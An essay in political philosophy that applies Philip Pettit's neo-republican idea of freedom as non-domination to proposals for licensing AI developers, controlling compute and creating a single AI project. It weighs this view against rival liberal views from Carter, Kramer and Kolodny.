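# Republican non-domination as an objection to centralized control of AI

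## The objection and the proposals it is aimed at

Neo-republicanism is a school of political philosophy which holds that people are free only when nobody has unchecked power over them. (The name refers to the Roman republic and its later admirers, not the American Republican Party.) Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to develop it. He and his colleagues developed the idea with slavery, colonial rule, marriage and employment in mind, but it also bears on the current dispute over whether governments should have the final say about who may build and release the most advanced AI systems. Supporters of such control mostly defend it by its results, above all the disasters it might prevent. A neo-republican could accept that it would have all these results and still object that it gives governments unchecked power.

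### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave with a well-meaning master. The law lets the master whip the slave or order him about whenever he likes, but the master leaves him alone year after year. On the view that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, so this slave has a good deal of freedom. Neo-republicans think this is plainly wrong, because the slave can do as he wishes only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow without answering to anybody.

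The idea is old. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, quotes the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world", just as much as the man who serves the worst. A century later, Richard Price said the same of whole communities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* gives further examples of the rival view's strange implications. If freedom is only the absence of interference, the slave of a mild master is freer than the slave of a brutal one. A slave who studies his master's moods and learns to stay on his good side becomes freer as he gets better at it. And a colony that an empire has governed lightly becomes less free on winning independence if its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Neo-republicans accept that the slave who learns to please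 his master is better off than he was, but deny that he is any freer.

These are appeals to intuitions that not everyone shares. Some critics think that talk of domination is a roundabout way of saying that people want to be secure against interference, which the ordinary negative view of freedom can also express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit answers that an exceptionally kind master may offer that security and still be a master.

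*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives a milder example than slavery. A boss has the power to fire an employee for speaking out about the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit thinks the employee has latitude but not liberty, because what they can say still depends on the boss's will. To *interfere* with someone is to remove, replace or misrepresent one of their options, or credibly threaten to. Power to interfere is *arbitrary* when its holder can use it more or less at will, unchecked by the people subject to it. Calling power arbitrary in this sense does not imply that it is unjust or that its holder is capricious.

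The history of the idea runs from Roman law to the 1990s. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century legal textbook, divides all people into free and slave, and separates the legally independent from those in someone else's power, in a passage reprinted in *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*. English opponents of the crown took up the contrast in the seventeenth century, as did the American colonists in the eighteenth. Around 1800 the simpler idea of liberty as absence of restraint replaced it, a change that the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence*, attributes to alarm at the democratic demands of the American and French revolutions. Skinner began to question the modern picture of liberty in lectures of 1984, as Dawson and de Dijn recount in *Rethinking Liberty before Liberalism*. His early studies held that the republicans had an ordinary negative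 idea of freedom and believed that only citizens of a self-governing state could keep it. Pettit (1997) argued in *Republicanism* that they understood freedom differently, as the opposite of domination, and Skinner largely adopted this view in *Liberty before Liberalism*, a lecture he gave that November. The Roman part of this history is the least certain. Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome*, points out that *arbitrium*, the Latin root of "arbitrary", usually meant a considered judgement, and that Roman jurists defined a slave as someone's property. A grown son under his father's legal power could still become consul and order his father to dismount. The philosophical claim doesn't depend on this history, though its defenders often appeal to it.

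### Licensing, compute control and a single project

Three proposals would centralize control of advanced AI, in the sense of giving one body or a few the final say over it.

**AI licensing** is a rule that a company may develop, release or run certain AI systems only with official permission. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one possible version, in which a developer would need a licence before starting work on a model and would have to meet conditions throughout training and release to keep it. The safety argument for licensing is that people could misuse a model. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants mandatory vetting because a model might help someone develop bioweapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Sexton concedes that such catastrophes are still theoretical but says that the capabilities, especially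 in cyber, are real. Another reason to check early is that once a developer has put a whole model online, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can download and alter it, and no regulator can recall it.

**Compute control** means that governments limit or monitor the chips and data centers developers use to train and run AI. Its advocates favor it because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which are hard to hide. A government can therefore count them and perhaps notice a dangerous project before the model exists. Governments can also use compute to decide which models need a licence. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring a licence to train any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations). Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing the risks.

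**A single project** is the most centralized proposal. One government, or several acting together, would build the most advanced AI and stop anyone else from doing so. Suggested models include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Supporters hope it would end a race in which each developer skimps on safety because it fears the others will. It would also slow proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to many independent holders, by keeping the most capable models in one guarded place.

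Licensing has the longest political record of the three. OpenAI advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, though the federal government later fought the attempts of American states to regulate the most advanced systems. In June 2026, Washington began to use something close to a licensing power without a licensing law. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes an executive order of June 2 that set up a "voluntary" oversight system, which the government used within weeks to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* names the companies as Anthropic, whose Mythos-class models the administration effectively restricted from deployment, and OpenAI, which it asked to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group, which wants stronger safety rules,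 calls the result de facto licensing. Even if the officials had excellent reasons, a neo-republican would object if they could have made or dropped these demands as they pleased.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Centralized AI control gives some body the power to interfere with what people may do with advanced AI.
2. That power is arbitrary: the body can use it more or less at will, unchecked by the people subject to it.
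3. Arbitrary power wrongs the people subject to it, whether or not its holder uses it and however well.
4. So centralized AI control wrongs the people subject to it, and pointing to its good results does not answer their complaint.

This kind of objection is *outcome-independent*, meaning it doesn't depend on how well anyone uses the power or on the results. It would apply to a licensing office on the day it opened, before it had rejected any applicants.

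The first premise is the easiest to accept, because a body that can refuse a licence can remove an option, which counts as interference on any of the usual definitions. The significance of "centralized" is less obvious. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, an essay on AI and power, suggests that power is more worrying, other things equal, when one agent holds it over more people. That seems right, but concentration is different from arbitrariness. A national licensing board could hold enormous power and still have to justify each decision before a court, while the owner of a small firm might hold arbitrary power over six employees.

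The objection therefore depends heavily on premise 2, which will be true of some schemes and false of others. Neo-republicans do not oppose law or regulation as such. Pettit thinks it is better to live under a fair law that restricts people's choices than under a kindly master who restricts nothing. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator who refuses half of all applications, under rules that applicants can contest and voters can change, may be less objectionable than one who approves everything as a favour.

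Premise 3 makes the argument's moral claim, which goes slightly beyond what the kindly master example supports. The example is meant to show that unused arbitrary power makes people less free. To conclude that such power also wrongs them, one has to add that people have a claim on others not to reduce their freedom in this way. Most neo-republicans would readily add this, at least for the choices that matter to a free life, but it is far from clear whether training a very large AI model is one of those choices.

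The conclusion also leaves open whether governments should adopt these measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats republican freedom as one good among several, which can conflict with others. Someone could accept all four steps and still favour licensing to avoid a catastrophe, but they could not consistently tell the people subject to it that they have nothing to complain of because everything turned out well.

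Premise 3 doesn't mention governments either, so it can't be applied only to the state. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the same reasoning against technology companies, whose advertising and social media algorithms shape what people do and think but give them little means of holding anyone to account.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the public argument over licensing rests instead on predictions that could turn out false. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, is a typical example. It says that the American aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, and that a similar regime for AI would bring delay, uncertainty and compliance costs that discourage companies from experimenting. But aircraft may be a poor guide to software, and an AI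 regulator might finish its reviews in weeks.

A simple way to sort such objections is to imagine that the policy succeeds. Suppose that after five years licences arrive within days, officials have never refused one for political reasons, and the system has stopped two serious attacks. Someone who opposed licensing because they expected it to be slow and useless should now change their mind, or has at least lost their main reason for opposing it. Someone who holds that nobody may have such power over others has no reason to change their mind, because they always accepted that the power might be used well.

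Some objections can be read either as forecasts of abuse or as republican objections to unchecked power. The Center for Data Innovation also warns that pre-approval would politicize AI, and suggests that a recent dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily hold up the company's commercial releases. Read as a forecast, this means that officials will abuse the power, and evidence that they had not done so would count against it. On the republican reading, Anthropic would have been negotiating at the government's mercy even if no official ever delayed a release. The think tank probably means the forecast, since it goes on to discuss distorted incentives and companies competing on regulatory positioning, but it could also make the republican argument.

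The right response depends on which kind of dispute this is. Better evidence, such as trial results, data on delays or incident counts, can in principle settle a dispute over facts, but not one over whether anyone may hold the power at all. A regulator who meets that second objection with more risk estimates has not addressed it. Changing the power itself would help, for example by giving the people subject to it a way to overturn decisions. Neo-republicans make the same point about a master, whose power over others should be reduced whether or not his character improves.

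This immunity also limits the objector, because if good results can't count against premise 3, bad results can't support it. An opponent of centralized control who relies on the premise can use a bungled licence or a corrupt official only to illustrate what arbitrary power allows. Opponents can also fall back on the premise when their predictions fail, and outsiders can find it hard to tell who always held the principle and who has only just adopted it.

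Opponents of AI licensing, compute control and a single AI project make both kinds of objection, often in the same paragraph. Would any part of their opposition hold regardless of the evidence?

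## What counts as domination, and whose freedom is at stake

Part of the republican objection might hold, but only if centralized control would put somebody under arbitrary power in a choice that matters. The example of the kindly master doesn't help much here, because he has power over almost everything his slave does, whereas a licensing official would have power over one activity, carried out mostly by companies.

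According to Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another to the extent that it has arbitrary power to interfere in at least some of the choices open to the other. Pettit has kept this basic definition, but he has since changed how he explains "arbitrary" and said much more about which choices count.

### Options, interference and power

Pettit now defines a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. Two ways of doing something are the same option unless the difference matters to the person or would conventionally matter. Someone who wants to complain to a newspaper rarely cares whether they send a letter or an email, so these are one option. A student who wants help with an essay may not care which of several similar AI models provides it. But a doctor who can't send patients' records to an outside company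 cares a great deal whether she can download a model and run it on her own computer. A ban on downloadable models would take an option from her but perhaps not from the student.

Interference covers more than preventing someone from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a cyclist. Crushing the bike removes the option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with the worse one of riding after a repair, and persuading a gullible cyclist that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option. An AI regulator could interfere in each of these ways, or threaten to. It could refuse a licence, make unlicensed training expensive with fines, or exaggerate a model's dangers to scare off customers. It could also warn a developer that its next release might run into trouble.

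According to Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), a reward that people can turn down adds an option and leaves the old ones alone, while an offer they can't refuse reduces their freedom just as a penalty would. This distinction applies to the "voluntary" oversight system that Washington set up in June 2026. If a developer could decline to take part and release its model anyway, the government has only made an offer. If declining would bring trouble, the system reduces the developer's freedom even though it is called voluntary. The second description seems closer, judging by how the administration held back Anthropic's Mythos-class models.

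On Pettit's account, an agent dominates a choice only if it can interfere in it more or less at will. Domination comes in degrees, and it is greater when interfering is less difficult or dangerous for the agent. A licensing office for AI would therefore make the state's power over AI companies more dominating, unless it came with new checks, because it would make that power much easier to use. Congress can already ban a model, but it needs majorities in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature. A licensing official might only need to leave an application unprocessed. This helps to answer the objection that a licensing office adds nothing because the state can already do what it likes to AI companies.

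The agent must also know that it has the power. An agency that had overlooked an old statute allowing it to stop training runs would not dominate anyone through that power until it discovered the statute. But the people subject to the power can be dominated without knowing about it at the time.

### From tracking interests to being under control

In 1997 Pettit explained arbitrary power in terms of interests. According to the *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), interference was not arbitrary if it tracked the shared interests of the people subject to it, as they themselves judged them. Majority approval was not enough, since a majority may ignore what a minority needs. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) describes this early view as also requiring that something force the powerful to serve everyone's interests, even if they already happened to do so.

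Critics thought that this turned freedom into a moral notion. Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, recounts the philosopher Ian Carter's objection. Suppose a government closes a road for the common good, against the wishes of some drivers. Whether it has made them less free seems to depend on whether the common good should come before their private plans, and therefore on a view about what governments are for. Nobody could then use freedom as an independent standard for judging governments, because they would have to decide whether a government had acted properly before they could tell whether it had reduced anyone's freedom.

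Pettit replied, in work of 2008 and then in *On the People's Terms* (2012), that domination depends on who controls the power. Interference doesn't dominate people if they can check it themselves, and whether they can is a question of fact. To control a process, Dzoba explains, people must have some influence over it and use that influence to push it in a direction they want. Someone who votes at random, for example, has influence but not control.

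Pettit illustrates control with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses her that night, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following instructions that she can change by the next day. If he had taken the keys on his own initiative because he saw that she drank too much, he would have dominated her, however well he judged her interests.

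A benevolent ruler can pass the 1997 test and fail the 2012 one, though benevolence alone is not enough for either. Suppose a council of guardians watches the ruler, studies what the people take their shared interests to be, and will depose him if he stops serving those interests. He is then forced to track them, so his power isn't arbitrary by the 1997 test. But the people can't instruct the ruler or the guardians, who would go on governing in the same way even if everyone asked them to stop. He therefore dominates the people by the 2012 test, because they don't control his power.

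Some people might picture a good AI agency in a similar way. Independent scientists would sit on its board, inspectors would enforce a strict charter to protect the public, and neither politicians nor companies could pressure the board. Such a board might pass the 1997 test, but its insulation from politics would count against it under the 2012 test unless the public had some other way to direct it.

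There is some disagreement about how much Pettit changed his mind. The encyclopedia's entry on republicanism says he came to prefer "uncontrolled" because it is clearer, and that some early passages may have misled readers about what he always meant. *What is arbitrary power?* treats the early and recent accounts as two different views and raises objections to both. The case of the guardians suggests that the two formulas do differ, whatever Pettit intended. The political theorist Frank Lovett defends a third account, which requires only that effective rules or procedures, known to everyone concerned, reliably control the power. A board of scientists bound by published criteria could pass Lovett's test even if nobody outside the board could change the criteria.

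### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Almost everyone is subject to someone else's will in some choices, but most of these choices don't matter much. Having no say over where to sit in a café is much less serious than having no say over where to live. Pettit allows that dominating any choice may be somewhat bad, but he thinks the serious complaint arises when someone dominates a person. This happens when their power reaches that person's *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for flourishing in a society. His 2026 examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house and making contracts. The 2024 chapter adds freedom of thought and religion, owning and trading property under accepted rules, and changing jobs.

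Pettit treats freedom as a status. People have it when the law and social norms protect an adequate range of their choices to an adequate degree, and do the same for everyone else. He gives two reasons for not simply adding up how much freedom each person has across all their choices. Power over a choice can vary in so many ways that a total would be hard to produce. Republicans also traditionally thought of a free person as the equal of other free people, and a score would not guarantee that equality.

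Pettit also requires that a basic liberty be one that everyone can have together. People must be able to exercise the choice however many others are doing so, which rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. They must also still be able to enjoy it when others exercise it. Nobody would get much out of a liberty to address an audience whenever they wished if the whole audience were doing the same. The law can often solve these problems by adding rules, such as the rules of the road or of debate, that give everyone the liberty to drive on the correct side or to speak in turn. In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds that a basic liberty must be compatible with the other basic liberties.

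To decide which liberties deserve protection, and how much, Pettit uses what he calls the *eyeball test*. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the kind of fear or deference that comes from someone's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they feel it, since a timid person may cringe before people who have no power over him and a defiant one may stare down a tyrant. Someone who flatters a rich acquaintance in hope of an invitation doesn't fail the test either, because the flattery isn't a response to a power to interfere. Protection needn't be absolute, since people may have little to fear from trivial penalties, and social disapproval sometimes restrains the powerful well enough without a law.

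The test leaves much room for disagreement about new technology. Basic liberties change with a society's technology, so a liberty can be basic even if Cicero would not have recognised it. But the 2024 chapter gives two standards for basic liberties that don't obviously agree. Under the first, the set of protected choices is too narrow if it leaves out any further choice that everyone could exercise and enjoy together. Under the second, the basic liberties should be the ones essential for functioning properly in one's society. Playing chess with a computer would meet the first standard but probably not the second.

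### Training, publishing, using and working with AI

Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model, but that doesn't settle whether everyone could be free to train AI models at the same time. Pettit thinks people can have an equal liberty to travel even though only some of them can pay for a private plane. Similarly, everyone could have the liberty to buy computing power and train models with it, under the ordinary rules of property and trade, although few would ever train a large one.

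Danger is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that a certain kind of model would let its holder cause mass deaths, and that everyone was free to train one and use it as they liked. This would resemble an example that the encyclopedia's entry on domination takes from Andreas Schmidt, in which two equally matched gunslingers face each other in a lawless place. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other, since each can kill the other at will. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that although they depend on each other's arbitrary will, this isn't domination, because neither has a lower status. Either way, the gunslingers can't securely enjoy their other liberties, and neither could people in a world full of such models. A liberty to train them at will would therefore not be basic.

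Describing dangerous training as a form of something more general, such as research or trade, does not help either. Pettit accepts that a broad liberty entails narrower ones, as the liberty to communicate entails the liberty to convey a particular message. But he adds that exercising the narrower liberty must be consistent with other people's basic liberties, and he gives prohibited hate speech as an example that fails this condition.

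This argument covers only models that really are dangerous, and which ones are is a disputed question of fact. It may also leave safer forms of training among the basic liberties, since the law can permit training, as it permits driving, under rules that protect everyone else. Many countries require a driving test, and few drivers think the examiner dominates them. A training licence could work in much the same way, as long as the official who issues it cannot refuse applicants at will.

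Other activities have a better claim to protection than training does. Publishing a paper about how to train models is ordinary speech, and publishing source code is close to it, since programmers read code as well as run it. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are harder to classify. Hardly anyone reads them to find out what the developer thinks, so putting them online is more like handing out a machine. But researchers do study weights, and people who want to work without a company's permission need them. Even if publishing weights counts as speech, it would still have to be consistent with other people's basic liberties, and a developer can't take weights back once strangers have copied them.

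Using AI passes the joint-enjoyment requirement most easily. Millions of people can use a model at the same time, and prices can ration computing capacity when it runs short. It is less clear whether using AI matters enough. Someone who now writes, studies and runs a small business with a model's help could reasonably say that losing access to all such models would damage their ability to communicate and manage their affairs. That claim is harder to make about losing one model when close substitutes remain. So the objection is much stronger against a body that decides which AI systems anyone may use than against one that occasionally delays a release.

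Pettit's list also includes the freedom to change jobs, which a single project would threaten most. If one government-run laboratory were the only place allowed to build advanced AI, a researcher who fell out with its director could not take her skills to a competitor. She could still work in other parts of computer science, so she would not be a serf. But the director's power over her career would give her good reason to defer to him.

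### Companies and the people behind them

The licensing and compute rules under discussion would fall mainly on companies. In his 2026 paper, Pettit assumes that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, meaning individual human beings. If dominating a group matters, that is because of what it does to the group's members. He takes this assumption from Niko Kolodny, the philosopher he is arguing with, and doesn't defend it at length. But it fits the rest of his theory, since a company has no life of its own in which to flourish and can't look anyone in the eye. Companies can still be responsible for dominating people, though on this view they can't be wronged by domination themselves.

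An AI company therefore can't complain on its own behalf that a regulator holds arbitrary power over it. Anyone who objects to that power has to show which people would be subject to it, and in which of their basic liberties.

Shareholders are probably not the best candidates for domination. They have a basic liberty to own and trade property under accepted rules, but those rules can include safety regulation. A fall in share prices is not domination either. A teacher whose pension fund holds some stock in an AI company has no reason to fear the licensing office or defer to it. A founder who has put most of her working life into the company has a better case, though it rests more on her work than on her wealth.

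Users may have a stronger complaint, and there are far more of them. In Pettit's example, lifeguards hired by a local council would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. People who depend on AI would be in a similar position if officials could decide at will which models users could have and for what purposes. The regulator would never deal with users directly, but it could control what they do by controlling what companies offer them.

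Pettit's account is harder to apply to users abroad. In his 2024 chapter, a free society protects its own members, roughly its permanent adult residents, so it does not have to protect a programmer in Kenya who loses access to a model because of a decision in Washington. Elsewhere he argues that peoples should not dominate one another, which might give Kenyans a complaint as a nation.

The complaint that holds up best concerns what people at the company feel able to say. If officials can hold up a release whenever they like, an executive can no longer simply criticise the administration. She can criticise it and put the release at risk, or keep quiet. The officials' power thus replaces an option that belongs to one of the oldest basic liberties. Her employees are in a similar position if their jobs depend on the release. The company's size doesn't protect them and may make things worse, since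 more money and jobs depend on each decision. They could resign and speak freely, but so could an employee who might be fired for speaking out about the government, and Pettit does not think that being able to resign makes that employee free to speak.

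## Why power that is never misused could still wrong people

An executive who keeps quiet because officials could delay her company's next release has lost something, even if they never delay it. Most people would agree, whatever their view of freedom, because her silence is already a loss. The harder case is a licensing office that would leave her alone whatever she said, but where only the officials' good character ensures this. According to premise 3 of the objection, she has a complaint about that office too. Republicans have several reasons for thinking so, and these don't all support the same conclusion.

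### Flattering the doorkeeper

Pettit's best-known argument extends one that Berlin used against Thomas Hobbes. As Pettit reads him, Hobbes thought that a choice is unfree only when something blocks the option the person prefers. Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then make himself free by learning to like prison. To avoid this result, Berlin, who compared options to doors, held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to go through.

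In 2011 Pettit turned this argument against Berlin himself. Suppose a doorkeeper is inclined to shut one of the doors. On Berlin's account, the person choosing could become free by fawning on the doorkeeper until he likes them enough to leave it open. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as saying that the prisoner can free himself by changing his tastes. So freedom requires that the doors be open and that no doorkeeper be able to close them. A doorkeeper who leaves every door open still has what Pettit calls standby control, because people get through only with his consent.

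Imagine the head of a small AI company whose first licence application fails. She starts praising the licensing director in interviews and hires his former deputy, and her next three applications succeed. She is better off, but it would be odd to say she has freed herself from the director, because she has only become good at pleasing him.

Growing fond of a prison cell is not quite parallel to flattering the jailer, though, because flattery can get the prisoner out. A follower of Berlin could say that flattery makes people freer and that we dislike the idea because flattery is degrading. A hostage who charms a guard into letting her go, for example, has become free by degrading means. Pettit's best answer is that the hostage has escaped the guard's power, while the head of the company must keep the director happy for as long as she needs licences. On this view, the company head is unfree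 because her dependence continues, but Berlin's defenders may be able to explain that in their own terms.

### Equal standing

The republican case also rests on the equal status that free people are supposed to share. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

In Pettit's example, the law gives a husband powers that his wife lacks. He may never use these powers and may wish he didn't have them. Still, she can live as she chooses only while his goodwill lasts, and he doesn't depend on hers in the same way. His regret does him credit, but it can't make them equals as a change in the law could.

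The argument from equal standing supports premise 3 better than the argument about flattery does. The flattery argument is about what we should call freedom, and someone could accept Pettit's definition without thinking that anyone has a duty to make people free in that sense. But people can hold a claim to equal standing against others, including a state that could change the law and doesn't. A licensing official who can end a developer's project without giving a reason has power over her that she doesn't have over him, however considerate he is.

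### Counting chances instead

Ian Carter and the Cambridge legal philosopher Matthew Kramer think the ordinary negative view of freedom can explain what is wrong with the kindly master. Both published replies to the republicans in 2008, and *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) summarizes the position.

Carter and Shnayderman begin their reply by considering which actions a person can combine. They borrow an image from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. A choice at one junction may lead to a main line with many branches or into a siding. A slave may be free to insult his master in the morning and free to visit the market in the afternoon, but not free to do both, because after the insult he would not be allowed to go. If he has to flatter his master to keep his other options, he is less free on the negative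 view too.

Carter and Kramer also count interference that never happens. They weigh each possible interference by how probable it would be if the person tried to do the thing it would prevent. So a slave whose master is in a good mood is still less free than someone with no master, because moods change and a harsher master may take over. Similarly, the head of the AI company who must praise the director can get her licences through flattery, but she is less free than a competitor whose regulator ignores what applicants say, because she can't both criticise the director and get her licences.

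Carter's "equivalent-judgements thesis" is that he and the republicans define freedom differently but will give nearly the same answers about who is freer than whom. He does not claim that the two definitions mean the same thing, or that this agreement is a reason to prefer his own. Being under someone's power and being likely to suffer interference might be one phenomenon, or two that usually occur together. If one can occur without the other, even rarely, those cases determine whether the republican objection is really independent of outcomes.

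### Two regulators

Suppose two countries require AI developers to renew an operating licence every year. In the first, the regulator is uncontrolled. Its director can refuse anyone without giving reasons, and nobody can appeal his decisions or dismiss him. But he is conscientious, and the chance that he will block a given harmless project, such as a translation tool, is 1 percent a year. In the second, the regulator is controlled. It publishes its criteria, developers can appeal to an independent body, and voters can replace the legislature that oversees it. Its staff are more cautious, and the chance that they will block the same project is 5 percent a year.

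On Carter and Kramer's view, the controlled regulator is worse for the developer because it would block about 50 of 1,000 harmless projects a year, while the uncontrolled one would block about 10. If the chances are independent from year to year, a project has about a 40 percent chance of at least one refusal in ten years under the controlled regulator, and just under 10 percent under the uncontrolled one. The appeals and elections count in this calculation only if they change those chances.

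But the 1 percent figure may be misleading. Perhaps it applies only to developers who stay on good terms with the director, and the chance of a refusal rises to 20 percent for anyone who criticises him publicly, while the controlled regulator blocks 5 percent of projects either way. If keeping quiet and speaking out count equally in measuring the developer's freedom, the average risk under the uncontrolled regulator is 10.5 percent, and it becomes the worse of the two on Carter and Kramer's view as well. (It would remain the better one if speaking out counted for less than about a fifth of the total, and it isn't obvious how to choose the weights.)

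Alternatively, the 1 percent figure may describe only the present director. If there is a one in ten chance each year that a hostile successor will take over and refuse half of all projects, the risk of refusal is nearly 6 percent. So anyone who puts an uncontrolled regulator's risk at 1 percent must already have accounted for its critics and its future directors. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer's advice that people who want to minimise the use of oppressive powers should typically try to stop anyone from accumulating them. Following this advice, a liberal who cares only about probabilities will often want the same checks as a republican.

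Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit only if the risk really is 1 percent, whatever the developer says and whoever becomes director. They must then say that the controlled regulator reduces the developer's freedom more than the uncontrolled one does. For Pettit, the uncontrolled regulator dominates developers if its power extends to their basic liberties, and the controlled one doesn't if its controls are adequate.

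Pettit can accept that the difference between 1 and 5 percent matters. He distinguishes a probability-based concern, which grows as interference becomes more likely, from a power-based concern about being under someone's power at all. Developers in both countries have the probability-based concern, and it is greater where the regulator is controlled. Only developers under the uncontrolled regulator also have the power-based concern, which would remain even if the risk of interference were one in a million.

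Pettit doesn't say how much extra interference people should accept to avoid domination. His 2024 chapter mentions using non-interference to compare regimes that do equally well in republican terms, which suggests that he would usually put avoiding domination first. That priority is hard to accept when avoiding domination means much more interference. If a regulator controlled by voters blocked 60 percent of harmless projects, few developers would feel freer under it than under an uncontrolled regulator that interfered much less. A republican could reply that voters probably don't control such a regulator, because they would have told it to stop if they could. That may be right if most voters would use the blocked projects, but it is less plausible if they like caution and have never heard of the developers.

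Carter and Shnayderman report a simpler reply from liberals, who say that a powerful person who is almost certain never to interfere is highly unrealistic. If one existed, the people under his power would have no cause for constant fear, and so there would be no reason to call them unfree. The point about realism seems correct, since someone who can refuse licences without giving reasons will probably treat his critics worse than his friends. But it does not settle whether people would be unfree in the rare exception, and anyone who claims that good results can never answer the objection needs to be right about that case.

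### Checks, goodwill and powers that nobody holds yet

Republicans distinguish an official restrained by law from one restrained by his own decency, even if both are equally unlikely to interfere. This distinction is open to question because a law only makes it risky, not physically impossible, for an official to lose an application. Legal checks might therefore seem to help only by lowering the probability of interference, just as decency does.

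Pettit would answer that legal checks change what an official can do with impunity. An official who would lose his job for burying an application faces that penalty whether or not he likes the applicant. If only his decency protects her, he could interfere without penalty as soon as he felt differently. Both officials might have a 1 percent chance of interfering, but only the unchecked one can interfere at will. Whether this difference matters to the applicant, apart from her chances of interference, depends on whether she has a claim to equal standing, so Pettit needs the argument from equal standing to keep his view distinct from Carter's.

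Carter and Shnayderman also object that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, Pettit's position implies that nobody is ever free, because some group might always seize the state and then do what it liked. They mock a related view, held by Christian List and Laura Valentini, on which even possible interference that isn't arbitrary makes people unfree. On that view, they say, a man is unfree to take a nap because his wife could stab him with a kitchen knife. They accept that Pettit can avoid this example, since the wife couldn't act with impunity, but think that the possible coup remains a problem for him.

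Pettit answers a similar complaint from Kolodny by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* some existing agent to interfere with people, or merely possible *that* someone will one day be able to. Only an agent who can interfere now, and knows it, dominates anyone. Plotters who have not yet organised are a danger that people should worry about in proportion to its likelihood. (Kolodny also argues that a people strong enough to check its government would dominate each of its members, which is a problem for popular control in particular.)

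The republican objection applies to compute control when officials already have the power to interfere. Suppose a government keeps a register of large data centers but has no power to close them. Someone may fear that a later government will add this power, but how seriously to take that fear depends on how likely the change is. Now suppose the chips contain a remote off switch, which officials know about and may use without anyone's permission. The republican objection applies at once because the officials already have the power, even if they sincerely mean to keep the switch for emergencies.

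### The objection as a forecast

If Carter and Kramer are right, premise 3 needs rewriting. Arbitrary power would reduce people's freedom only to the extent that it made interference likely, and any wrong it did them would have the same limit. Goldwater notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that both concede the corresponding point about slavery, that whether anyone would interfere with the slave is a question of likelihood and so a contingent fact.

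Similarly, someone who objected to a licensing office on the day it opened would be making a forecast. The office's later conduct, such as how often it refused harmless projects or how it treated its critics, could confirm or refute that forecast. A short list of refusals wouldn't be enough to refute it, because developers may have avoided refusals by being careful not to annoy anyone. On Carter and Kramer's view, the forecast depends on what would have happened to developers who were less careful, which is still a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer.

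The forecast might well be correct. Carter says that he disagrees with republicans about the meaning of freedom, not about their policies, so his followers could demand published criteria and independent appeals as strongly as Pettit's. The two groups would disagree about these checks only if the office turned out to be safe without them.

### Kolodny and being set beneath another person

Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the legitimate objection is to being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy, which he calls *subordination*. He traces the human dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals. On this view, the kindly master wrongs the slave because he ranks above him, and the slave's exposure to the master's will matters chiefly as one way of being subordinated.

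Subordination covers some cases that domination leaves out. People can be subordinate because they have less influence over third parties than others do, or because others get more respect for no good reason. In an office where everyone listens to one of two colleagues and ignores the other, the two may be unable to interfere with each other, yet Kolodny could still find something wrong.

In another way the idea is narrower, because greater power subordinates someone only if it shows in the relationship. It can show when the stronger person uses the power or welcomes it, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate them. It can also show when the weaker person submits, by fearing the power or by being grateful when it isn't used. Even then, Kolodny thinks the relationship is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if the power is what he calls tempered. Power is tempered when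 it is brief or limited in scope, when people can easily escape it, or when the stronger person holds it under rules that treat everyone as equals.

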